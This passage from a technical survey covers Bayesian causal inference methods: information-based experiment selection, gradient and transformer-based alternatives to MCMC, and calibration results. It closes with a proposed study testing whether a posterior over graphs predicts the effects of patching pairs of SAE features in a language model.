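When experiments are scarce, the posterior can guide the choice of the next one. The usual criterion is expected information, which is how much an experiment should reduce the uncertainty about the question of interest, averaged over its possible results. It is the mutual information

I(Q; result of experiment a | data so far)

where Q is the quantity the investigator wants to know, such as one effect or the whole graph.

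In the earlier tie, A → B → C and C ← A → B each have probability one half. Patching A gives no information about which graph is right, because both predict the same result. Patching B identifies the right graph, which gives one bit of information, so the algorithm would patch B.

*Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch et al., 2022) applies this criterion to Gaussian process networks. The algorithm searches for the most informative value to set for each variable, then picks the variable whose best value is expected to give the most information. In simulations with 20 variables, it started from 50 observations and collected five samples per experiment. It recovered the graph more accurately than experiments on randomly chosen variables, though random experiments that also varied the value did well too. For questions about one particular effect, choosing experiments to learn that effect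 worked better than choosing them to learn the whole model.

The criterion takes a lot of computation, since in principle the algorithm must simulate the possible results of each experiment and update the posterior for each result. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) avoids the repeated updates by using simple summaries of the current posterior.

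Using the posterior to choose interventions is rarely worthwhile for single features, because patching all of them may take less time than choosing. It makes more sense for the 166 million triples, where the investigator can test only a small fraction. But the investigator can use the posterior to find only combinations that are promising under at least one of its graphs. If a backup feature has never been active in the data, the posterior provides no particular reason to patch it together with the feature it would replace.

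### Substitutes for MCMC

Newer methods avoid moving slowly from graph to graph. Toth, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Rao-Blackwellising Bayesian Causal Inference*, use gradients to learn a probability distribution over orderings of the variables. For each ordering, they sum exactly over all parent sets up to a maximum size, using Gaussian processes to model how each variable depends on its parents. On simulated nonlinear data with 20 variables and 100 samples, the learned graphs differed from the true ones by 13 edges on average, compared with 42 for the best of three other methods. The true graphs were of a type that suits a limit of two parents per variable. On linear data from the same type of graph, the difference was 47 edges, compared with 55.

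For features in different layers of a network, whose order is already known, an investigator needs neither MCMC nor this replacement for it.

A more radical approach is to train a neural network to do the whole inference. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer, MACE-TNP, on simulated data. Each simulation draws a random causal graph and random equations, then uses them to generate a table of observations and the results of an intervention. The transformer learns to predict those results from the table. Many graphs could have produced a similar table, so the best prediction averages over them in proportion to their posterior probability, and training pushes the transformer towards this average. Once trained, the transformer needs only one forward pass to make predictions for a new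 data set.

Dhir and colleagues compared MACE-TNP with the MCMC method of Giudice and colleagues on data with three variables. They scored each method by the negative logarithm of the density it gave to the true results, so lower is better. On data from Gaussian processes, the kind of data the MCMC method assumes, MACE-TNP scored 564 and the MCMC method 629. On data from random neural networks, MACE-TNP scored 528 and the MCMC method 707. With 20 to 40 variables, MACE-TNP beat the other methods they ran, but the MCMC method needed too much computation to include.

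MACE-TNP's simulated training data take the place of a prior, so they need to suit the data it will be used on. A version trained only on Gaussian process data scored 608 on the neural-network data, instead of 528. SAE activations are mostly zero and contain no random noise, so they would need their own simulations. When Dhir and colleagues hid a common cause, the error levelled off above zero as they supplied more samples. But in a simple case where observational data could not determine an arrow's direction, adding five interventional samples brought the predictions much closer to the truth.

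The uncertainty estimates of such models also need checking. *FADO* (2026), another model trained on simulated causal systems, gives intervals that should contain the true value 80% of the time, but they contained it only 29% to 67% of the time, depending on the type of data. Wider intervals tended to go with larger errors, so they were still useful for ranking predictions. *Do-PFN* (2025) instead gave slightly too wide intervals in test cases where the data could identify the effect.

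### A proposed test

A small study could show whether a posterior over graphs can predict the effects of patches that nobody has run. Nobody appears to have carried out the design proposed below.

The investigator picks one behaviour, then uses gradients on a separate set of prompts to choose 20 SAE features that seem to affect it: seven in an early layer, seven in a middle layer and six in a late one. She records each feature's activation at a position that plays the same role in every prompt. The outcome is the logit margin.

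To fit the model, she records the features on 500 prompts. For each of ten features, she then reruns 50 of these prompts with the feature's value replaced by its value on a partner prompt, for a total of 1,000 runs. Taking the value from another prompt reduces the risk of off-distribution edits. The order of the layers fixes the direction of every arrow. She computes the scores with Gaussian process networks, using a kernel that allows parents to interact. The score omits a feature's factor in the runs where she patched that feature, and it uses the differences between patched and unpatched runs.

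If each middle or late feature may have up to three parents and the margin up to five, the model needs about 25,000 local scores. If each score takes one second with 1,000 samples, one processor would finish in about seven hours. Computing time for exact Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of samples, so 2,000 samples would take more than two days and 10,000 samples more than nine months.

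The test uses 200 new prompts, with single patches of the other ten features and joint patches of all 190 pairs. Including the unpatched runs, this takes 40,200 forward passes, or less than a minute at 1,000 per second. Measuring the effects is therefore several hundred times faster than inferring them. The study would aim to find out whether the method can be trusted in cases where nobody can measure the effects.

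For each test patch, the model gives an 80% credible interval for the average change in the margin. The intervals must account for the sampling error in estimating this average from 200 prompts. If the model is well calibrated, the interval should contain the measured effect for about 152 of the 190 pairs (80%). If the pairs were independent, any count from 141 to 163 would be consistent with good calibration. The true range is wider because each feature appears in 19 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

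*Interventional Processes for Causal Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) warns that intervals that are too wide in some places and too narrow in others can average out to the right overall coverage. The investigator should therefore report coverage separately for single patches, pairs within a layer and pairs across layers. Pairs are likely to be the harder test, since the intervals for interactions were the worst calibrated in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), a study of methods that choose experiments to find which factors matter.

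The predictions also have to be better than simpler ones, because a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between features. It could give every patch the same wide interval, covering the middle 80% of all effects. For the 45 pairs in which the investigator patched both features during fitting, the obvious comparison is the sum of the two measured effects. For the other pairs, she can add gradient estimates.

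*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) used a stricter series of predictors for the effects of joint ablations in a model of DNA sequences. The first sums the single effects, the second multiplies that sum by a fitted constant, the third fits a separate contribution for each component, and the fourth adds terms for pairs. Only an improvement from the third to the fourth is evidence of interactions. Ablating two of the model's components separately raised the loss by just 0.022 and 0.006, but the two interacted strongly when ablated together.

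The choice of behaviour matters for the same reason. Indirect object identification is a good candidate because its single effects are known not to add up. The compiled programs in InterpBench would be a poor one, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 of them, no component interacts with the rest of the network.

The clearest evidence against the method would be low coverage on the joint patches, say below 60%, together with errors no smaller than those from adding single effects. The graph would then have added only false confidence. Refitting with 1,000 recordings instead of 500 would help explain such a failure. If the intervals narrowed and contained fewer of the measured effects, the likely cause would be a problem that more data cannot fix, such as a hidden common cause or an equation of the wrong form.
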